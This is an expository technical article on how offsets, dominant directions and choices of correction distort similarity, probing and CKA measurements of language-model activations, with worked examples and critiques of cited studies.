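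Whitening did more damage in Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu's *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024). They trained linear classifiers on embeddings from eight models for seven tasks, and whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 model-task combinations. LLaMA's average accuracy fell from 81.45 to 66.24 per cent, and BERT's from 79.47 to 76.28 per cent.

Accuracy probably fell because whitening magnified low-variance directions and the classifiers then fitted noise in them. Lost information is an unlikely cause, since a linear classifier can undo whitening. Limited data would make the overfitting worse. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and its accuracy fell from 90.36 to 60.80 per cent on a task with 3,777 examples, but only from 87.08 to 75.90 per cent on one with 10,664. The smallest dataset is an exception, since accuracy there fell by only five points, though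 it was already low before whitening.

Timkey and van Schijndel describe corrections such as standardising as prerequisites for any analysis based on similarity, while Ren and colleagues advise against full whitening by default. These positions are compatible because standardising helps when a few coordinates have made cosines almost meaningless, while whitening mostly adds noise to an embedding that already works well. A researcher can first measure the offset and the spread of variance, then choose the mildest correction that deals with them.

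### When two corrections disagree

Reblitz-Richardson found that standardising raised the participation ratio from near 1 to 39 in Qwen2.5-7B and 89 in Llama-3.1-8B. But the ratio also rises when the directions that standardising enlarges contain only noise, so a higher ratio cannot show that similarities measured after standardising are right.

In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction associated with refusing a request lies within the span of three directions representing moral content. The score was the share of the refusal direction that falls within that span, and control directions were scored the same way. After standardising, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10, which suggests that refusal is unusually close to moral content. After projecting out the dominant directions, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55, which suggests the opposite.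 Refusal's score barely changed, so the conclusion depended on how each correction changed the controls' scores. The two corrections also gave conflicting results in Llama.

Both corrections prevent the largest coordinate from dominating, but they give different weights to everything else. Suppose three coordinates have standard deviations of 100, 10 and 1, and consider these vectors:

- moral content: (100, 10, 1)
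- refusal: (100, 0, 1)
- control: (0, 10, 0)

Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The cosine with moral content is then 0.82 for refusal and 0.58 for the control. Projecting out the first coordinate instead leaves (10, 1), (0, 1) and (10, 0), and the cosines become 0.10 for refusal and 0.995 for the control. Standardising keeps the largest coordinate at a reduced weight and enlarges the smallest, while projecting out removes the largest and lets the next largest dominate. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the largest coordinate carries relevant information and whether the smallest is more than noise, neither of which can be determined from the similarity scores.

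Reblitz-Richardson treated the disagreement as a sign that the activations were unsuitable for the test, and recommends changing the prompt format or the token position rather than choosing between the results. The study moved the measurement to the control token just before the model's answer in a chat, where no coordinate held more than 5 per cent of the variance. This removed the original problem, but in OLMo-3 even known moral directions overlapped less with the moral set at this position than random directions did. A low score for refusal would therefore have been uninformative there, so Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgement instead.

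As a check, the study also uses OLMo-3, which has no dominant coordinate. A sound test should give the same verdict on such a model with or without standardising, and this one did. That result supports the method in general, but it cannot show which correction is right for Qwen or Llama. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that standardising can flatten meaningful differences in variance along with the unwanted ones.

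### How the reference sample changes the result

Every correction except ranking relies on a mean, and usually on variances, estimated from a reference sample. Ren and colleagues estimated means from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. For vectors of length one, the typical sampling error of the mean is √((1 − ρ)/N), where N is the number of sentences and ρ is the squared length of the mean. For e5-large-instruct, this is only about 0.002, but a large sample can still be unsuitable.

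The choice of input mattered far more. Adding an instruction to classify the text increased the length of the model's mean vector from 0.849 to 0.926 and rotated it by 30 degrees. The old and new means were 0.46 apart, more than 200 times the sampling error. An instruction for web search rotated the mean by only 8 degrees, and using ten languages instead of English alone rotated it by 13. Subtracting a mean computed on plain sentences would therefore leave a substantial offset in vectors produced with the classification instruction.

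The weighting of the sample also affects the results. Each word in a list of word vectors normally counts once, although some words are thousands of times as common as others. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weighted words by their frequency when estimating the mean and variances. On a set of sentence-level tasks, this raised the score of whitened vectors from 52.21 to 66.92 and that of centred vectors from 45.17 to 52.25. Sampling tokens from ordinary text applies this weighting automatically, unlike sampling equally from a list of words or concepts.

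In transformers, a few tokens with massive activations can distort the estimates. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens but a value of 3,000 on one token in a thousand. Its overall standard deviation is then about 95. Standardising shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation to about a hundredth, so it contributes almost nothing to comparisons between ordinary tokens. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recommends estimating standard deviations from tokens in the same format and position as those under study, and excluding the tokens that attract massive activations.

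Whitening also involves choosing a regularisation term, ε. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used 0.0001 to limit the magnification of noise, Ren and colleagues used 0.000001, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* used 0.001. The effect of ε depends on the scale of the vectors. If vectors have length one and 1,000 coordinates, the average variance per direction is at most 0.001. An ε of 0.001 would then give a typical direction at most half the variance it would have after full whitening, while 0.000001 would hardly affect it. If activations are a hundred times as long, the variances are 10,000 times as large, and either value would whiten a typical direction almost fully.

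A reference sample can also leak information about the test into the correction. Choi avoided this by re-estimating the correction from papers published before 2020, then using it to predict collaborations from 2020 onwards. Activations need the same precaution, because a score may not hold for new texts if the researcher estimated the correction from the texts used for that score.

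## Null comparisons: probes and concept directions

A shared offset cannot raise the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, which computes w·x + b from an activation x using learned weights w and a constant b. Suppose a researcher replaces every activation x with Dx + c, where D is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. A new probe with weights D⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of D times w) and constant b − w·D⁻¹c gives the same output as the original for every input, so centring, standardisation and whitening leave the probe's accuracy unchanged. Dominant directions cause problems when training penalises large weights, and when researchers compare the directions that represent different concepts.

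### Penalised weights and cosines between directions

Many probes have an L2 penalty, which adds the squared length of the weights to the training error. A property that lies along a low-variance direction needs large weights, so the penalty suppresses it. In ridge regression, a common probe for numerical properties, this penalty multiplies the weight along a principal component of variance λ by λ/(λ + α), where α is the penalty strength. With α = 1, a component with variance 100 keeps 99 per cent of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 1 per cent. The probe can therefore miss a property that the activations contain.

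Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, trained penalised probes on uncentred activations for 27 concepts, such as male versus female. Average accuracy was above 99 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, but in Gemma-2-9B it was 50 per cent for 25 of the concepts, no better than guessing. They suspect that the uncentred inputs interacted badly with Gemma's normalisation. Training may also have stopped before reaching the exact solution, because a shared offset in the activations cannot affect that solution if the penalty excludes the intercept, as it usually does. Either problem would have lowered the probes' accuracy, not inflated it.

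The cosine between two directions depends on how the activations are scaled. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. If the first coordinate of every activation is divided by ten, the weights must become (10, 1) and (10, −1) to keep the probes' predictions the same, and their cosine rises to 0.98. The same rescaling shrinks the first coordinate of a difference between two groups' mean activations. A coordinate with huge values therefore dominates the cosines between differences of means, but has little effect on the cosines between unpenalised probe weights.

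Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changed the cosines between activations in two small image classifiers without changing any predictions. He applied an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer and its inverse to the classifier's weights. The cosines changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other, and activations kept only about eight of their ten nearest neighbours. The middle layers of a transformer allow fewer such transformations, because their normalisation steps depend on the lengths of activations, which a general matrix changes.

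*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the same argument about a language model's final activations. Training depends only on the predicted probabilities, and many different geometries give the same probabilities, so there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines to reflect meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that a difference of means can be calculated without any measure of angle, whereas principal components require one. Researchers must still choose a measure to score how close two differences of means are.

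A dominant direction can also inflate scores for how concepts combine. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tests whether an image's vector is a sum of one part per concept, and reports R², the share of variance that such a sum explains. In a two-dimensional example, a dominant direction gave a high R² even though the vectors did not have this additive structure, and whitening reduced the score to 0.509.

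### Permuted labels

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit almost any labels in its training data. Testing it on new examples reveals most of this overfitting, and a permutation test estimates the scores still possible by chance. In a permutation test, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels among the inputs, then retrains and retests the probe.

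*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) used 636 sentences scored from −5 (despair) to 5 (compassion and peace). Ridge probes on five models' vectors explained 63 to 79 per cent of the variance in held-out sentences' scores. None of 200 shuffles did as well in any model. The usual p-value formula, (1 + shuffles that did at least as well)/(1 + total shuffles), gives 1/201, or about 0.005. This is the lowest value that 200 shuffles can produce, so it does not measure how strong the result is.

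The test rules out a chance match between vectors and labels. It doesn't show that the probe detects the intended property, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else about the sentences, including their vocabulary and length. Zhao therefore also ran a baseline using word and word-pair counts, and reports that these counts did not account for the results.

Shuffling labels only within groups of examples can rule out the explanation that a probe detects nothing but the group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same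 position, which preserves the link between position and success. Probes trained on the true labels beat this control in all 50 cases. The average gap in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences, so each sequence receives another's labels in their original order. On a task that tracks whether a count is odd or even, the control probes stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97 per cent. On a harder task with a baseline of 17.7 per cent, the real probes reached at least 93.8 per cent. In these experiments, neither position nor the probe's capacity can explain the real probes' accuracy.

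### Control tasks

Permuted labels are a weak test when words recur, because the same word gets different labels in different places. A probe can't memorise one label per word, as it may have done with the real labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses this with a control task that gives each distinct word one random label wherever it appears. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, "dog" might always be labelled a verb. A probe can succeed on this task only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

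On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the network could have memorized a tag for each word. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, at 97.2 compared with 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may be due to words being easier to identify from its activations.

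Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe could learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and it scored 74.5 per cent on the control task. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper concludes that activations can also help with learning random labels, so control accuracy isn't due to the probe alone. This is consistent with the task's design, in which each word keeps the same random label, because activations that clearly identify words make any such labelling easier to learn.

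*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that must memorise the labels needs more bits, even if it ends up equally accurate. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still describe control tasks as a standard baseline, but they use the term for any random labelling of the inputs. Readers therefore need to know how a study assigned its random labels, because the labels test for memorised words only if each word always gets the same one.

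### Concept directions and the shared mean

The simplest concept direction is the average activation over texts that express the concept, but this contains the offset common to all texts. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as

x = αf + b + v

where f is the concept's direction, α is its strength, b is the offset and v is everything else about the text. If v averages out, the mean over many texts approaches αf + b, with α now the average strength. Subtracting the mean of ordinary training text, which is approximately b, leaves αf. Without this step, two unrelated concepts can look as alike as A and B in the corpus of four.

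Jorgensen and colleagues tested centring through activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then listed the top-ranked tokens for each average. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", while the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

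Centring also made the vectors more effective. In another experiment, Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-J-6B to perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Centring raised average accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent, mostly by improving performance at naming capitals and translating into French. It did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it would help.

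Subtracting one group's mean from another's also removes the offset, but it can introduce a new shared component. Suppose a researcher subtracts the same neutral group's mean, n, from the means of two concepts, p and q. If p, q and n are mutually perpendicular and equally long once the offset is removed, then p − n and q − n have a cosine of 0.5, even though the concepts have nothing in common. Using a separate neutral group for each concept avoids this only if the neutral groups do not resemble each other.

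### Random directions with the right covariance

A researcher can judge whether two concept directions are unusually close by comparing their cosine with those of random directions. If the random directions are drawn uniformly in 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine has a magnitude of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Almost any two directions from a real model would look related by this comparison, because both have large components along the same high-variance directions.

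Removal experiments have a similar problem. When Zhao removed the direction that best predicted the state-of-mind scores from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B and retrained the probe, R² fell from 0.781 to 0.273. Removing a direction learned from shuffled labels lowered R² only to 0.776. But the real direction held 4.8 per cent of the variance, while the average across the 2,048 dimensions is about 0.05 per cent. The control shows that removing just any direction doesn't do this much damage, but it doesn't test the effect of removing an unrelated direction with equally high variance.

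A covariance-matched null accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others. The researcher estimates the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, draws random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and scores them in the same way as the concept directions. The 95th percentile of these scores is a common threshold for evidence. This null closely resembles a permutation test. If n₁ and n₂ activations receive their group labels at random, the difference between the group means has covariance Σ(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). This is a multiple of Σ, so shuffled labels produce directions much like the random draws when the groups are large.

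The null saturates, and stops being useful, when one direction holds nearly all the variance. Almost every random vector then points along that direction or directly away from it, so the absolute cosine of a random pair is close to 1. Reblitz-Richardson found this saturation in two of three instruction-tuned models. The 95th percentile of the absolute cosine between random pairs was 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in OLMo-3-7B. In Qwen, the directions for two related concepts, ethics and moral content, fell short of the 0.995 needed as evidence of a relationship, even though their absolute cosine was as high as 0.90.

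These thresholds agree with the participation ratios for the same activations, which imply a typical random cosine of about 1 for Qwen, 0.82 for Llama and 0.15 for OLMo-3. Qwen and Llama have higher values because of their dominant coordinates. When the null is saturated, the cosine between two directions can't show whether they are related.

Scores for projection onto a set of directions saturate differently from cosines. A unit vector's projection score is the length of its component within the span of the set. When nearly all random vectors point along one dominant direction, they score about the same as that direction. For the span of three moral-content directions, Reblitz-Richardson reports a 95th percentile for random vectors of 0.92 in Qwen but only 0.36 in Llama, even though Llama's threshold for cosines was 0.90. This is probably because Llama's dominant direction lies mostly outside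 the span. One score can therefore remain usable in a model where another has saturated, so each needs its own null.

Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to standardise the activations and recompute both the directions and the null, although this can conflict with projecting out the dominant directions.

### Known directions that score no higher than chance

A comparison can also fail without a dominant coordinate. As a positive control for the projection score, Reblitz-Richardson left out one known moral direction at a time and projected it onto the span of the others, where it should score high. At the control token just before OLMo-3's answer, these directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for covariance-matched random directions.

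The largest coordinate there held only 0.2 per cent of the variance, and standardising lowered the threshold only to 0.52. The threshold stayed high because the activations varied along too few directions. If the variance effectively occupies PR directions, where PR is the participation ratio, a random vector's projection onto the span of three directions typically has length √(3/PR). The table gives this estimate for two token positions, using participation ratios from Reblitz-Richardson.

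| Model | Ratio, last token of request | Typical random score | Ratio, token before answer | Typical random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 62.8 | 0.22 | 14.7 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 0.27 | 8.6 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 0.18 | 10.2 | 0.54 |

In OLMo-3, the known moral directions scored about the same as a typical random direction, so a low score for refusal would have been uninformative. The comparison can still work when the participation ratio is low. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio at the corresponding token was 9.4, but known moral directions scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48. The positive control, scoring known moral directions, is therefore a more direct check on the comparison than the participation ratio.

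The study then compared single directions at this token. In OLMo-3, the absolute cosine between the directions for refusal and moral judgement was below 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. This rules out a strong similarity. It gives little evidence for Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the model actively separates the two, because about a third of random pairs would also fall below 0.10 if their cosines are roughly normally distributed.

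All these failures come from one research programme on four models. The saturated null appeared in two of the models and the failed positive control in one. The programme reports only the failures it caught, so its results cannot establish how common such failures are elsewhere. But saturation should arise wherever the same few directions dominate the covariance.

### The "causal" inner product

Another approach is to replace the ordinary cosine with a measure of angle suited to the model. Park and colleagues start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as English or French and male or female, and require their directions to be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property causal. To find one, they use the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into predictions and has one vector γ for each token. They assume that learning whether a randomly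 chosen word is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a family of possible inner products, from which they choose the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

This is the same as whitening the directions with the covariance of the token vectors and then taking their ordinary dot product. The choice isn't unique because the assumptions leave one free scale for each concept.

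Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, as they had predicted. They also checked whether word pairs for the same concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ in a consistent direction. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these differences aligned much better with the concept's direction than differences between randomly paired words did.

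*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that the first result is weak evidence. The same whitening also gave nearly perpendicular directions for meaningless categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and for untrained token vectors. Joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular too, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Whitening spreads the token vectors out, and random vectors with 2,000 coordinates have a typical cosine of only 0.02 anyway. This criticism doesn't apply to the second result, which includes a comparison with random word pairs.

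Acharya and colleagues tested whether the inner product helps carry concepts between languages. They whitened the vectors of the source language, rotated them to match those of the target language, then reversed the target's whitening. They scored the result by the cosine between the transported concept direction and the one found directly in the target language. For comparison, they aligned the languages with a rotation alone.

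An improvement over the plain rotation could have come simply from shrinking dominant directions, whichever they were. A matched-spectrum control tests this possibility. Any covariance matrix can be written as UΛUᵀ, where U holds the principal directions and Λ their variances. The control keeps Λ but replaces U with random perpendicular directions, so it rescales vectors by the same factors but along meaningless directions.

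Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and the random version beat it in 51.0 per cent. Their average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from evening out the variance and not from the particular directions. But there was hardly any benefit to explain, because neither version really improved on the plain rotation.

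The negative result applies to only one use and one version of the inner product. The covariance came from each language's own tokens, without centring, and included a regularisation term of 0.1. If most of the variances were far below 0.1, that term would have made the whitening nearly a uniform rescaling, and all three methods would have agreed whether or not the inner product was any better.

The study also found that concept directions lie mostly outside the directions along which token vectors vary most. When principal directions were added in order of decreasing variance, they had to account for 92.6 per cent of the total variance, on average, before they captured half of a concept direction's squared length. For random directions, the figure was 75.8 per cent. Subtracting the vectors of paired words can itself produce this pattern, because it cancels whatever the words share. But SAE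 directions, which involve no subtraction, also tended to lie along low-variance directions in the three models tested. Whitening enlarges these low-variance directions.

### A whitened comparison from 2026

Zhu and colleagues used whitened cosines to study why training on mathematics and code made two Qwen2.5 models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their safety direction is the mean activation after a refusal minus the mean after a compliant reply, for 520 requests. Their reasoning direction is the difference between correct and incorrect solutions, averaged over four sets of problems. The cosine between the two was negative from layer 10 of 36 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 of 28 in the 7B model, with an average size of about 0.13.

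This is small, but it could still be well above chance. If whitening worked perfectly in the 3B model's 2,048 coordinates, two random directions would have a typical cosine of 0.02. The consistent sign across layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because each layer's activation includes the outputs of earlier layers, so neighbouring layers are not independent tests.

Whitening also cannot correct for how the researchers chose the groups. The correct solutions were reference answers, while the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts, so the reasoning direction may partly reflect who wrote each solution, not just whether it is correct. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions that the same model wrote would reveal this problem, but shuffling the labels would not.

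## Re-analyses: similarity between layers, languages and models

Researchers also compare whole sets of activations, such as those from two layers, from English and French sentences, or from two models. The simplest score, the mean cosine of matched pairs, averages the cosine between the two activations for each input. It requires both sets to use the same coordinates. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and neighbour overlap avoid this requirement by comparing how inputs relate to one another within each set.

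### CKA and neighbour overlap

To compute CKA, a researcher centres each set and takes the dot product of every pair of inputs within it. This gives one list of dot products per set, and CKA is the cosine between the two lists. If X and Y hold the centred activations for the same inputs, one input per row, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

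Suppose one model represents four inputs as (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and another represents them as (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, −1) and (−10, 1). The first coordinates are identical and the second coordinates are uncorrelated, yet CKA is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. The first coordinate has 100 times the variance of the second, and because CKA depends on squared variances, it counts 10,000 times as much. Standardising each coordinate in both models lowers CKA to 0.5.

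Neighbour overlap finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each set and measures the share that appear in both. In the example, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with k = 1 the overlap is also 1. If thousands of inputs shared each value of the first coordinate, the second coordinate would determine which were nearest, and the overlap would fall.

| Score | Can a shared offset inflate it? | Can a few high-variance directions dominate it? |
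|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of matched pairs | Yes | Yes |
| CKA | No, if centred | Yes |
| Neighbour overlap | No | Yes, especially with few inputs |

An offset can change which inputs are nearest when nearness is measured by cosine similarity. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the overlap between the k nearest neighbours in two unrelated sets of n inputs averages k/(n − 1), regardless of how the activations are distributed.

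### Why neighbouring layers look alike

A layer's output is its input plus an update. If the update is perpendicular to the input and 0.3 times as long, the cosine between input and output is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96, regardless of what the layer computed. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) subtracted each layer's mean, then measured cosines between adjacent layers in six Pythia models over 10 million tokens. The cosines increased with model size. Subtracting the mean removes the offset shared by all inputs, but not the part of each activation carried over from the previous layer.

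Residual connections make layers look alike only if each layer's update is not too large relative to its input. In GPT-2, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) found that activations were 10.9 times as long after the first layer as before it, and that the initial embeddings had a cosine near 0 with every later layer. It concludes that residual connections cannot explain the consistent geometry it found across layers. But these measurements show only that the first layer's update is much larger than its input. Later layers could still resemble one another because residual connections carry the first layer's output forward.

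Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how similar layers would be solely because the residual stream carries earlier updates forward. If all updates vary equally and are unrelated to one another, the CKA is 16/32 between layers 16 and 32, and 31/32 between layers 31 and 32. The average over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself, is then always above 0.5. Their "effective depth" is one divided by this average, so in this case it stays below 2 however many layers the model has.

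Gahtan and colleagues measured centered kernel alignment (CKA) between layers in 16 language models, using 10,000 passages and averaging the activations within each passage. In 15 models, the layers were more alike than they would be if their updates were unrelated. The researchers attribute most of the difference to correlations between updates. When they removed each layer's top principal component, the result appeared in all 16 models, so a dominant direction is not the cause.

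They also tested untrained models with random weights. Converted back to average CKA, their figures for Llama-3.1-8B are about 0.68 after training and 0.89 with random weights, so training made the layers less alike. In Qwen3.5-4B the figures are 0.92 and 0.66, so training made them more alike. High similarity between layers is therefore no evidence that most of a trained model's layers are unused.

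A more direct approach is to compare each update with the stream it is added to. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) interprets a cosine near zero as the layer writing something new, a negative cosine as erasing what is already there, and a positive cosine as strengthening it. This comparison leaves out the carried-over part, but an offset shared by the updates and the stream could still raise the cosine.

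### Are transformer layers nearly linear?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported a score of 0.99 for predicting each layer's activations from the previous layer's with a linear map. The score is the fraction of variance that the best such map explains. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as its input and completely unpredictable from it, copying the input leaves 0.01/1.01 of the variance unexplained, which already gives a score of 0.99.

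Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates were small, and that the score fell considerably when they predicted the update alone. The claim that activations change almost linearly from layer to layer therefore still holds, but it is weak evidence about whether the layers' own computations are linear.

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) excluded the carried-over part by predicting each feed-forward block's output from its input. In GPT-2, the best linear map explained between 22 and 99.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the block. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size with the same nonlinear function, the explained variance followed a very different pattern across the 12 blocks.

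Even these scores can reflect a dominant direction. In the GPT-2 block that scored 99.6 per cent, the linear map explained only 16 per cent of the variance in the median coordinate, and a map with a single output direction did almost as well as the full one. In Pythia's first block, the overall score was 92 per cent and the median was 89 per cent, so that block was close to linear in most coordinates. Dominant directions can also lower a score. When Whipp trained a linear map step by step instead of solving for it exactly, the uneven variances slowed training so much that the map for another GPT-2 block scored 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scored 0.95.

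A linear map can explain most of the variance and still be a poor replacement for the block. In the first block of a 160-million-parameter Llama model, the map explained 96 per cent of the variance, but substituting it raised perplexity by 76, from a baseline of about 41. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a more extreme case: keeping only the eight principal components that held 95 per cent of the variance raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

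### Why longer texts look more similar

To compare texts of different lengths, researchers often average each text's token activations and take the cosine of the averages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that this cosine depends on length. Suppose each token's activation is the shared mean plus an independent deviation. Averaging n tokens leaves the mean unchanged but divides the average squared length of the deviation by n. With ρ for the average cosine of single tokens, the expected cosine of two unrelated texts with m and n tokens is approximately

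ρ / √[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]

With ρ = 0.64, the cosine between unrelated texts is 0.64 for single tokens, 0.95 for ten tokens and 0.99 for a hundred. Subtracting the shared mean first would make the expected cosine zero at every length. Tokens in a real text share a topic, so their deviations from the mean cancel more slowly than the formula assumes.

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on translated sentences in Mistral-7B, using 442 English–French pairs and 428 English–German pairs. The ratio of the shorter text's length to the longer one's explained 23 per cent of the variance in cosine for French and 33 per cent for German, but less than 1 per cent of the variance in CKA for either language. The ratio is an imperfect measure because the formula depends on both lengths, not just their ratio. Texts of 10 and 20 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.96, while texts of 100 and 200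 tokens, which have the same ratio, have an expected cosine of 0.996.

The effect was larger for programming code. In four code models, the length ratio explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variance in how much closer Python was to other languages than they were to one another. Mitra and Kumar argue that Python looks close because its programs use fewer tokens, and that the same problem affects claims that multilingual models work internally in English. But their formula gives shorter texts lower cosines, which would make Python and English look less central. Length does confound these comparisons, but the formula doesn't explain why either language looks central.

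### Does CKA solve the problem?

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA as a default, but their CKA results are hard to interpret. They calculated CKA separately for each sentence pair that had at least three tokens appearing in both languages, using only those tokens. The average was 0.9997, which they take as evidence that the languages converge almost completely.

With so few tokens, a high CKA is possible by chance. If three activations are all equally far apart in both sets, their CKA is exactly 1 however the researcher pairs them. The paper's formula also omits centring, so a large offset pushes CKA towards 1, as it does cosine similarity. Recomputing the score with shuffled tokens would show how much of the 0.9997 reflects matching content. A score so close to its maximum has little room to vary with length or anything else.

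The chance level of centred CKA has an exact formula. If PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two sets, the average CKA over every possible pairing of n inputs is

chance CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

The corpus of A, B, C and D has a participation ratio of 2, so comparing it with itself under random pairings gives an average CKA, or chance level, of 2/3. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, the participation ratio in the sample would be about 819 and the chance level about 0.80. Gröger and colleagues show that for n inputs spread evenly over d directions, the chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n when there are many more inputs than coordinates. They mention corrected versions of CKA that remove this bias, and their permutation method closely matched one of them.

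Removing the bias does not stop a few directions from dominating CKA. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest single coordinate held 9 per cent of the variance on average. If another 767 uncorrelated coordinates shared the remaining variance equally, this one coordinate would account for 88 per cent of the sum of squared variances. Variance is far more concentrated in models with massive activations, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found.

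*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in two LLaMA-2 chat models, changes in CKA from layer to layer closely followed changes in the top three principal components. The match disappeared when the comparison included the top ten. Whitening would give the other components more weight. It would also raise the participation ratio and therefore the chance level, so whitened CKA needs many more inputs.

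### Do models converge on a common representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations of the world become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model processes images and another text. They compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and found that more capable language models shared more neighbours with the image models.

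Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models. Following the original method, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. This favours larger models because wider models can have a higher CKA by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers, which makes a high maximum more likely by chance.

To correct for both, they shuffled which caption belonged to which image, applied the same shuffle to every layer and took the maximum again. They repeated this many times to get a distribution of chance maxima, then used its 95th percentile as the floor for a normalised score, with negative values set to zero. Correcting each pair of layers separately would not have been enough, because picking the highest-scoring pair afterwards would raise the result again.

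The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but find little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

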